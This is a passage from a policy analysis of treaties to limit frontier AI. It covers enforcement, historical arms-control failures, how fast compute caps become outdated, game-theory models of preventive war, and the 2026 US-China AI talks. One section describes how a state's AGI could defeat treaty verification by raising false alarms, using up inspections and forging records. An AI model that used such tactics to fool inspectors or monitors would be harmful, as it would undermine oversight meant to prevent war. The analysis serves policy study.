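They also recommend partial penalties for breaches that nobody can prove. If the parties punish only when they are 90 per cent sure, a state could commit a series of small breaches, each with a 50 per cent chance of being an innocent mistake, and never be punished. Fining the state half the normal amount for each one would remove that advantage. But innocent states would sometimes be fined too, so governments would probably accept partial penalties only if they were small fines or temporary restrictions.

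Under the MIRI draft, a council that finds a violation can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. Ordinary sanctions may do little to stop a state that expects AGI to make it rich or unbeatable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that the parties can't switch off each other's data centres, and concludes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is valuable to a state that expects to keep trading with others, but it is uncertain how much a state with advanced AI would need to trade.

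Cutting off the violator's supply of chips is better aimed at the offence, but it also works slowly. Gan assumes in his model that computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, if a state got no new chips, its computing power relative to a growing rival's would halve in six months and fall to a quarter of its starting level in a year. That would matter in a long contest, but it would hardly affect a breakout that takes three months or a state that makes its own chips.

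### The MIRI draft's protective actions

As a last resort, the MIRI draft allows "protective actions", such as a cyberattack on an AI project, the seizure of chips, or a military strike on a data centre. Any party may take one if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. Except in an emergency, the party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

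The draft tries to limit such actions. They must be necessary and proportionate, and a state may not use them to seize territory or overthrow a government. The attacker must publish a statement explaining its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate against it. The council reviews each action afterwards.

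Spelling this out has some value, since a state is less likely to cheat if it knows in advance what others might do. Scher and colleagues also want chips kept in fewer places, partly because that would make them easier for a state to disable. But their precedents are poor guides to a dispute between the United States and China. They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges, as well as the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In each case, the target had no nuclear weapons to respond with. A nuclear power would find it hard to keep a promise not to retaliate after an attack on its most valuable data centres.

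The council's consensus rule makes this worse, because the United States and China can each block inspections and findings of violation. If one of them suspects the other and the council deadlocks, the draft offers no collective step between asking for an explanation and each government acting alone. The suspicious government could impose its own sanctions first, but it could also decide that the matter was an emergency and take protective action, which doesn't need the council's approval in advance.

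The article also gives no grounds for acting against a state that has ordered its existing AGI to prepare an attack, because the draft doesn't forbid such an order. Other states would have to rely on the general right of self-defence, and governments already disagree about how long before an attack that right begins.

### Four agreements that broke down

Past arms agreements show how long governments take to discover a breach and decide what to do. The four cases below are all failures, so they are weak evidence of how often such agreements fail.

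| Agreement | Breach or exit | How others knew | Time involved | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme | Defectors | About 17 years from the signing to the first senior defector | Russia admitted it in 1992, but inspections later stalled |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Russia tested a banned missile, according to the United States | Intelligence | About six years from the first tests to a public accusation, then five more | The United States left in 2019 and the treaty ended |
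| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | The United States left, and Iran later exceeded the limits | Both acted openly | Three years from the deal to the US exit | Sanctions, then air strikes in 2025 |
| New START, 2010 | Russia halted inspections, then suspended participation | Russia acted openly | Five months from the halt to a formal US finding | Both sides promised to respect the limits, and the treaty expired in 2026 |

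The Biological Weapons Convention set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a leak, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. The first senior scientist to defect, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989.

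The programme employed tens of thousands of people. The earlier example of a secret AI project assumed that each insider had a 1 per cent chance per year of revealing it, which was evidently far too high for a closed society. Many Biopreparat workers didn't know the whole purpose of their work, but enough did that the secret's survival is worrying. If a state could keep human scientists quiet for that long, replacing them with obedient AIs might reduce the risk of leaks less than one would first expect.

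Governments have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the convention. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected one proposed method because it might expose companies' proprietary information, another example of the transparency-security trade-off.

Detection was quicker under the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001. According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a new cruise missile in the late 2000s. It flew the missile long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they produced a banned missile. An AI developer could similarly divide a forbidden project into jobs that inspectors would approve separately.

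The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014. Russia denied it, said the missile's range was below the limit and accused the United States of violations. After years of argument, the United States gave six months' notice and left the treaty in August 2019. Leaving was the obvious retaliation and the one grim trigger prescribes, but it removed the legal ban on the missiles Russia was accused of building.

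The international response to Iran was more effective at first. An opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. UN sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits and close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. Good verification did not keep the United States in the deal. It withdrew in 2018, arguing among other things that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and that Iran might still be cheating. As Wasil and colleagues describe, inspectors had found that Iran was complying, and it continued to do so for a time. It then reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened.

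The Iran deal had a clever rule for restoring sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, but none could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month over Russian and Chinese objections. The MIRI draft could borrow the idea by letting a challenge inspection go ahead unless both the United States and China agreed to cancel it. The suspected state might still refuse to let inspectors in, but it would then be openly breaking the treaty.

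New START collapsed without any hidden breach. The United States and Russia suspended inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia formally halted them in August 2022. In January 2023, the United States declared Russia non-compliant for refusing inspections and failing to meet in the treaty's joint commission. Russia suspended its participation the next month, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would still respect the limits on warheads and launchers, but neither could properly check that the other did. A dispute over a war had disabled a nuclear arms treaty, and an unrelated dispute could easily do the same to an AI treaty between similar rivals.

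In these cases, governments mostly took years to respond, even after the facts were public, and five months was quick. If breakout time is six months, a response that begins after five months has one month to work.

A state can also leave an agreement legally. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. The shorter period is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that is catching up. The longer period protects the remaining parties better if the departing state respects it, but a government that thinks a rival is about to overtake it is unlikely to spend a year giving up its chips.

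### When the violator has an AGI

Unlike those violators, a state with an AGI could use it at every stage of the dispute, starting with the alarms. Making alarms less believable may be easier than avoiding them. If the AGI set off enough alarms at compliant sites to raise the false-alarm rate in the earlier example from 5 to 20 per cent, an alarm would mean only a 19 per cent chance of a breach, even though a real breach would still trigger one 90 per cent of the time. The AGI could also use up the year's challenge inspections under the MIRI draft by making 20 innocent buildings look suspicious.

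The AGI could then argue the violator's case. Russia's officials could dispute a missile's range, but an AGI could produce thousands of pages of technical explanation, backed by consistent forged maintenance records, within the five-day deadline. It could also fabricate evidence that the accuser had cheated first. The accuser's AGI could examine all this, but other countries would have to decide which of two very persuasive AGIs to believe.

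A treaty can reduce this problem by giving most weight to records that the suspect could not have written afterwards. Fingerprints of a data centre's traffic and instructions would serve this purpose if inspectors already held them, because the suspect could not explain away a file that didn't match its fingerprint. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, and that a treaty can make the refusal a violation in itself. The same rule could apply to missing records. The parties would then only have to agree that a record was missing, without proving what it contained. Records are sometimes lost by accident, so the first penalty should be reversible, such as a temporary shutdown.

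An AGI might help a cheating state most at the punishment stage. Before cheating, the state could have its AGI identify the imports that sanctions would cut off, stockpile them and design substitutes. During a chip embargo, the AGI could get more out of the chips the state still had. It could also defend the state's data centres against sabotage, although the attackers would have AGI too.

Air strikes would work better against the hardware than against the AGI itself. If a strike destroyed 90 per cent of a state's chips, the state could run only a tenth as many copies of its AGI, and that reduction might be enough to stop a breakout. But any copy of the weights on a hidden drive would survive, and the state could recover as soon as it found more chips. The state might also have ordered its AGI to retaliate automatically. Since an obedient AGI would carry out that order without hesitation,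 the threat might deter the strike.

The states enforcing the treaty could also order their AGIs in advance to punish any confirmed breach. This would make punishment faster, but the threat would not be completely believable, because an obedient AGI would also obey an order to cancel. Removing the power to cancel would be reckless if the evidence could be wrong.

It seems more promising for each state to give the others some control over its chips before any dispute begins. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* mentions an arrangement in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. If the chips needed a new key every week, the other states could stop a suspected breakout within a week of finding it, and restart the chips if the suspicion proved wrong. Baker and colleagues advise requiring several parties to approve enforcement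 through such mechanisms, since a single keyholder could abuse them. In a treaty between only two states, that safeguard would need a third party that both trusted, because otherwise either could shut down the other's economy on a pretext. The keys wouldn't help states find a breach sooner, and they wouldn't affect chips the other states hadn't found.

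## Keeping the agreement in force when capabilities jump

An agreement can fail even if its parties detect every breach and respond promptly. A fixed limit on computation allows stronger AI every year as training methods improve. A state that expects a rival to pull far ahead may also attack despite the agreement, while it still has a good chance of winning.

### How a fixed cap ages

Suppose that training methods become three times as efficient each year. After one year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, will produce a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the day of signing. After three years, the gain is 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3). Nobody knows what the rate would be under a treaty, so the table below uses a slow, a middle and a fast rate.

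| Assumed improvement per year | Gain over three years | Value of a 10²⁴ FLOP run by then, in FLOP at signing | Time for 16 H100s to match a GPT-4-scale run by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 years |
| 6 times | 216 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 months |
| 16 times | About 4,100 times | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 9 days |

On the day of signing, the 16 chips that anyone may own without monitoring would need a century to match the computation used to train GPT-4. The legal ceiling starts at a twentieth of that computation. It allows the equivalent of GPT-4's training run after 33 months at the slow rate, 20 months at the middle rate and 13 months at the fast one. GPT-4 is an old model and poses little threat, but at the fast rate the ceiling allows the equivalent of a run 200 times as large as GPT-4's by the end of the third year.

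The rate is hard to estimate partly because it depends on what one measures. Matching an existing model is easier than surpassing it, since developers can copy known methods and train on the older model's answers. Some improvements help only very large runs, so a saving at a frontier laboratory may not carry over to a run on 16 chips. The treaty itself should also slow progress by limiting large experiments and banning some research, which makes past rates a poor guide. But drafters can't wait for a precise figure, because even the slow rate makes the cap badly out of date within three years.

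### Breakout time when AI does the research

A state that has AGI can order it to improve AI. Say a cheating state needs a 20-fold gain in efficiency to overtake everyone else. At the three assumed rates, human researchers would need 33, 20 or 13 months. If obedient AIs did the same research four times as fast, the state would need about 8, 5 or 3 months. In the earlier example, inspectors and governments took nine months to confirm a breach and act on it. At all three rates, that would be soon enough if humans did the research but too late if AIs did.

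The research might also speed up, because each improved AI would be better at finding the next improvement. If the first doubling in efficiency takes three months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, five doublings take about ten months instead of fifteen.

These figures could easily be too pessimistic. AI researchers still have to test their ideas, which takes chips and time, and the easiest improvements may come first. A better model also doesn't win a war by itself, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND, an American research institute, published with the University of Pennsylvania. A brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained units and thousands of small decisions on which people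 disagree. An attack over computer networks needs much less of this, so its breakout time could be far shorter than that of a conventional war.

A capability jump can also happen without any breach. If a party finds a much cheaper training method through research that the treaty allows, it may gain a large lead while complying with every article. Penalties for cheating would not apply, so the other parties would have to decide whether they can accept the expected lead.

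### Why promises may not prevent a war

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there is normally some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states sometimes fight anyway. They may misjudge each other's strength, because each has reasons to misrepresent its own. Or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement, which is the commitment problem. Powell (2006) traced several versions of this problem to one cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

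In a simple model, two states, A and B, divide a prize worth 1 in each period, such as territory, trade or influence. A now has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, after which the winner would keep the whole prize forever. War would also leave each side 0.1 worse off per period. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 per period to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war.

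Now suppose B is about to get much stronger AI, which will lower A's chance of winning. B can offer A the whole prize today in return for peace. But once B is stronger, it will give A only as much as A could get by fighting at A's new, lower odds. A knows this, so B cannot credibly promise more.

Let *p*₁ be A's chance of winning now, *p*₂ its chance later, *c* the cost of war per period and *d* the weight that A gives to everything after the first period. The first period then has weight 1 − *d*. A does better by fighting now if

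*p*₁ − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*p*₂ − *c*).

The left side is the value of war today. The right side is the value of the best peace B can offer, which gives A the whole prize for one period and leaves it in a weaker position afterwards. With *p*₁ = 0.6, *c* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.9, the condition becomes 0.5 > 0.01 + 0.9*p*₂, so A fights if it expects its chance of winning later to be below about 0.54. A drop of six percentage points is enough, even though A would still be more likely than B to win.

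A faster shift gives A more reason to fight because B has less time to compensate it. If the first period is long, so that *d* is only 0.5, A fights only if its later odds fall below 0.10. If the shift is almost immediate and *d* is 0.99, A fights if those odds fall below 0.59. An AI breakthrough that takes effect within months looks more like the second case.

Doubling the cost of war, *c*, to 0.2 hardly changes the threshold, because A's bargaining position after the shift also depends on that cost. But A can always take the whole prize today and give in later, which is worth 0.1. If war costs more than 0.5 per period, as a nuclear war plausibly would, fighting is worth less than 0.1, and A keeps the peace no matter how far its odds will fall.

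Powell's argument also covers disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. His example is Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. AI chips are similar. A state that surrenders chips under a treaty weakens its position in every later negotiation, so it may refuse terms that otherwise look fair.

### Where AGI might break the model

The calculation depends on several assumptions that AGI could upset.

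| Assumption | How AGI might change it |
|---|---|
| Both states know A's odds, now and later | Secret research could hide a real shift, or rumours could make A fear one that isn't coming |
| War settles the matter for good | Copied weights and known methods would survive an attack |
| War costs the same now and later | Sabotage might be cheap now, or AGI might make a later war cheap for B |
| The prize stays the same size | AGI might greatly enlarge both economies |
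| B can't bind itself | Foreign-held chips or an AI that refuses certain orders might bind it |

Some of these changes favour peace. If a strike on data centres would delay B by only a year, A gains much less by fighting than in the model. A growing economy may also help. If A's later odds will be only 0.3, peace is worth 0.28 to A, and A fights. But if peace doubles the prize and war would destroy the means of doubling it, peace is worth 0.55 and A accepts it.

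Fear of destruction, however, makes war more attractive. The model assumes that a weak state can give in and survive. If A instead believes that B would destroy it, and values destruction at −1 in every later period, peace is worth −0.8 to A. War then looks better even if it reduces payoffs by 0.7 per period, since it is still worth −0.1.

The rising state may also be a danger. In the standard models, it keeps the peace because it expects to grow stronger. But Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that weak and rising states have started wars, citing Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Treaty monitoring that covers only the declining state could therefore miss an attack by the rising one.

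### How likely is a preventive war?

A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be worse off if it fights later. If AGI can give one state a decisive lead, there is a simple case that the risk of preventive war is high. Nobody could punish the leading state for breaking its earlier promises, so its rivals have little reason to believe them beforehand. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy of deterrence by sabotage on the same fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places their view at the high extreme of opinion on the risk of preventive conflict and Zachary Burdette's work at the low extreme.

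Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and judge the probability of war low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This fits the model, in which the state that is losing ground attacks, because a monopolist loses ground as its rival catches up. If its odds will fall from 0.9 to 0.6, the inequality favours war by a wide margin, at least if war would do it little harm. An agreement therefore has to reassure the leader about the period after others catch up, as well as the laggards about the leader.

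Fearon (2025) argues against the idea of a decisive lead. To defeat a nuclear-armed rival safely, AGI would have to find and destroy almost all of the rival's weapons, or stop almost all of them from arriving. The weapons may be on submarines, mobile launchers and aircraft, or in hidden stores, with decoys among them, and nobody can rehearse such a strike. If a strike has 200 targets and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is only 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per target it is 82 per cent, which leaves nearly a one-in-five chance of nuclear retaliation.

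A perfect missile shield would have a similar problem, because a state could smuggle a bomb into a port instead of firing a missile. Fearon's present-day example is North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion, and rapid growth from AGI would not change that.

This is a strong argument against the most extreme fear, and it fits the model, since war would remain very destructive whatever happened to the odds of winning. But it applies only to states whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack, so most potential members of a treaty would still be exposed. Fearon also grants that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. And if AGI made existing nuclear forces more vulnerable for a time, states would rush to rebuild them, which would create other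 dangers.

A government could also strike because it wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers expect from AGI than on what it can do. He advises whoever is ahead in the race not to exaggerate AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. Companies that need investors have an incentive to exaggerate, and governments have limited influence over what those companies claim.

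Mueller is fairly optimistic that major wars can be deterred, because the harm they would do is obvious and leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks. Cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations are harder to deter, since the attacker may hope to escape blame. He also thinks China might prefer to let the United States develop AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. That strategy would fail if the first few months of AGI were decisive, so it is reassuring only if Chinese leaders expect to have time to do this.

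Threatening sabotage as a general policy also has practical problems. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Data centres are still plausible targets in a war that starts for other reasons. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

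Analysts also disagree about whether slowing AI down makes war less likely. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when states can't tell how far their rivals have got. If so, a faster and more open race might be safer. But Miles Brundage argues that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. If Kreps is right, a treaty that pauses AI development could prolong the dangerous period unless it includes good inspection, which would reduce states' uncertainty about their rivals.

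*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes several games between the United States and China. In a one-round game, both sides sabotage each other, even though mutual cooperation would produce the most growth. In these models, adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the outcome worse. Repeated play helped in the earlier example of monthly compliance, so its effect depends heavily on assumptions about who survives a lost round and what changes between rounds.

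Root finds some room for cooperation when the two countries share growing risks from misuse, proliferation and AI that doesn't do what its makers intend. Reliably obedient AGI would remove much of the last risk. Both governments would still want to keep AGI away from terrorists and other states, but that alone gives them less reason to restrain each other.

A deliberate all-out war between nuclear powers over AI seems unlikely. Limited, deniable sabotage seems much more likely, and it could start a larger conflict that neither side planned.

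### Caps that fall and dates for revising them

The parties could keep the strongest legal model at about the same ability by lowering the cap each year, dividing it by that year's improvement in methods. At the middle rate of sixfold improvement a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 4.6 × 10²¹ after three years, which is below the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring of training begins under the MIRI draft.

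The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall too, from sixteen H100s to one after two and a half years at the slow rate, a year and a half at the middle rate and one year at the fast rate. After that, the treaty would have to regulate single chips and eventually ordinary gaming computers. Lowering the caps can therefore work for a few years, but it can't hold AI at a fixed level for decades unless something also slows the improvement in methods.

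Setting the schedule in advance requires guessing the rate of improvement. If the parties plan for a threefold improvement each year and the real rate is sixfold, the largest legal run will be eight times as effective as they intended after three years. If they make the opposite mistake, the cap will be eight times stricter than necessary, and they will have given up useful AI for no benefit.

Regular reviews can correct such errors if they are frequent enough. To keep the value of a legal run from more than doubling between reviews, the parties have to meet about every seven and a half months at the slow rate, every four and a half at the middle rate and every three at the fast one. With an annual conference, as in Miotti's 2023 treaty, the value could grow sixteenfold between meetings. A sudden jump in test results, or the discovery of a much cheaper training method, should also trigger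 a review within days.

What happens when a review ends in disagreement matters even more. Under the MIRI draft, deadlock between the United States and China preserves a cap that grows weaker every month. An agreement could instead lower the cap on schedule unless both countries agreed to keep it where it was. The rule that restored UN sanctions on Iran reversed the default in a similar way to get around vetoes. One government might come to find the automatic cuts intolerable and leave, so the text should let the parties halt a cut quickly when both think it is pointless.

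When power is shifting, each review also gives the state that has grown stronger a chance to demand better terms on everything else. Confining reviews to technical limits, and fixing voting rights and shares of the benefits separately, would reduce this risk. But a powerful state could still threaten to leave unless the others reopened the whole bargain.

Some rules don't become outdated as training gets more efficient. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing for Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses look alike and inspection would expose too much. They would make military uses easier to recognise instead of trying to control AI as such. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require military AI to carry a verifiable digital mark, run on distinct hardware and stay off civilian networks. Members would require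 allies to follow the same rules in exchange for technology, much as nuclear exporters demand safeguards from their customers.

A requirement for separate military hardware applies in the same way whether a model took 10²² or 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It also creates less pressure to reveal trade secrets. But an obedient AGI in a civilian data centre can plan an attack as well as one on marked military hardware, so a state that meant to cheat would use the civilian one. The proposal is better suited to drones and missiles, which a rival can see, than to secret orders. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time. A power that reached one well ahead of the others would have much less reason to stay in the cartel.

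### Slowing research and sharing its results

Limits on research target the improvement in methods that makes a cap outdated. If they cut that improvement from sixfold a year to 1.5-fold, the gain over three years falls from 216-fold to 3.4-fold. The chip limit would then take almost seven years to shrink to a single chip, so lowering the cap would remain workable for much longer.

Limits on AI research also make secret research more rewarding. Suppose one state obeys the limits and its methods become 1.5 times as good each year, while a rival secretly orders its AGI to keep improving its methods sixfold a year. If they start out equal, the rival's methods will be four times as good as the first state's after one year and 64 times as good after three, with the same chips. Inspectors who only count chips would notice nothing. A research ban without a way to check what AI researchers are doing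 could cause the shift in power that the treaty is meant to prevent.

The treaty could require any party that discovers a much more efficient method to disclose it to the others. This would remove the discoverer's advantage and give every party a reason to support a lower cap. But it would also spread the method, which might then leak to states or groups outside the agreement. For adjusting the cap, the discoverer could more safely report only the size of the improvement, confidentially and with proof. That would do less to reassure a rival that still lacked the method.

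Sharing access to the AI itself could keep the weaker state from falling behind. In the worked example, A keeps the peace as long as its later odds stay at or above 0.54, so access would have to prevent most of the decline. Access over the internet is a poor guarantee, because the leader can cut it off. The leader could instead hand over the weights, which is permanent but creates another obedient AGI for everyone to worry about.

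The leader could instead transfer assets other than AI before the shift, such as money, land or military equipment, as long as B can't later take them back. If A's later odds will be 0.3, it needs extra assets worth about 0.24 per period to prefer peace. That is nearly a quarter of the whole prize, so a credible settlement could be expensive.

The weaker state can also protect itself. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. This approach doesn't require a rival's consent or a prediction of who will be ahead. If several states did the same, each would have less to fear from falling behind. But stronger defences also make it easier for a state to break a treaty and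 survive the response, so the approach can support an agreement but not replace one.

### Showing restraint

A state that expects to lead could try to convince others that it won't use its lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. They see two main obstacles. Promises that look like a sacrifice today may be trivial to a country that AGI has made far richer and stronger. And governments change, so even a sincere promise is weak evidence of what the next president will want.

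Their game-theory appendix shows that a loss deters a government from attacking only if the attack triggers it. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 10 points by exploiting a decisive lead. If it loses 4 points on gestures of goodwill whether or not it later attacks, it still gains 10 by attacking. It will gladly make the gestures to avoid a preventive attack in the meantime. If it loses the 4 points only when it attacks, the gain shrinks to 6. The penalty has to reach 10 before the promise is safe, and a large enough lead could make such a penalty impossible to impose.

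Public promises create this kind of penalty because breaking them damages reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for a victory over a rival, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States. Patell and Guest suggest several additions, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that developers use to train AI, keeping Congress better informed about secret weapons programmes and giving it more say before a first strike.

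The details of such laws would matter. A 2014 bill to reform American war powers defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. An AI-run attack could meet neither condition, because it could end within hours and involve no soldiers.

A promise of restraint can be useful without being completely convincing. For example, a rival might see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. The combined risk is 10 per cent. If the rival would attack at a risk of 8 per cent or more, measures that cut the chance of the lead being used this way from 40 to 30 per cent would lower the combined risk to 7.5 per cent and prevent the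 war. The rival may also expect to catch up in a few years, in which case the promise only has to last until then.

### A state that already has a decisive lead

None of these remedies reliably binds a state that can already defeat everyone else. It can ignore a falling cap, skip a review, keep its research secret and cut off shared access. Any restraint must be in place before the state gains that lead, and must keep working even after the state wants to escape it.

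Patell and Guest describe some speculative devices of this kind. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that it would lose them if it attacked anyone. It could build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or fit its data centres with switches that cut the power if it struck first. An aggressive state might try to seize the foreign chips, fool the weapons' sensors or build replacements without the restraints. But it would have to do this and defeat its rival at almost the same time, which is harder than defeating the rival alone. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such devices today, and it isn't obvious that the country should.

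A more optimistic argument is that AGI could solve the commitment problem it creates. Rival states have no court to enforce their promises, but an AI that controlled weapons and followed fixed rules might enforce them more impartially than any human institution. Even rivals with very different aims might prefer such a settlement to war, and small agreements could lead to larger ones as trust grew.

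An obedient AGI can't enforce the agreement, because it would follow its controller's next order instead of the rules. States would have to build an enforcer that none of them could command, which raises the same problems of joint construction and hidden loyalties as treaty-following AI. They would also have to give it real military power while no state was strong enough to refuse. The high stakes make a settlement attractive, but they could also lead to war before the enforcer was ready. If the states succeeded, the bargain would reflect who was powerful when they made it, and it might be impossible to change.

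Fearon's argument implies that nuclear weapons already discourage a leading state from breaking an agreement with a nuclear-armed rival. If the rival can still destroy several of the leading state's cities, the lead isn't decisive, and the leading state has something to lose by cheating. This protection requires no new technology or trust, though it works by threatening mass death. An agreement among nuclear powers would therefore be more durable if it left each confident that its deterrent would survive. States without nuclear weapons would have to depend on an ally's deterrent or on the leading state's restraint.

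## Getting from talks to binding limits

The United States and China, the states most likely to gain a decisive lead, have so far agreed to talk about AI and to set up a way to warn each other about incidents. Neither has accepted a limit on its training runs, chips or uses of AI, or agreed to inspections.

### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. After the Beijing meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. China's foreign ministry confirmed an "intergovernmental dialogue", as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recount in the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

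The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Holding the dialogue within trade talks gives it senior officials and regular meetings, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

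Later that month, each government published its own account of what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
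| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The difference hardly matters for an exchange of views, but in a binding text a party could argue that rules on "super intelligence" don't apply to ordinary models.

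Both texts give almost no detail about the incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody knows which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. China also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), so it may resist a system that only two governments run.

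The leaders went slightly further in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he promised "joint guardrails", again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

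Bessent added that both leaders wanted a human involved in every major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls more generally for AI to remain under human control.

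Even if signed, the understanding would do little about obedient AGI. It addresses the danger that a machine starts a war by itself, as did a 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden about nuclear weapons. If a president orders an AGI to disable a rival's missiles, a human has made the military decision and the AGI remains under human control.

The second round of talks that the September texts had promised was separate from the Shenzhen meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, dates that round to 27 November. Three days earlier, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system.

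Each side had described what it wanted from the round. Bessent expected the two countries to compare ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A Chinese state-media account, included in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed more topics: how to grade risks, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what should happen if a side fails to report one. A duty to report incidents, with a penalty for failing to do so, would be the first real obligation between the two countries on AI.

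### Calls to slow down, and Trump's refusal

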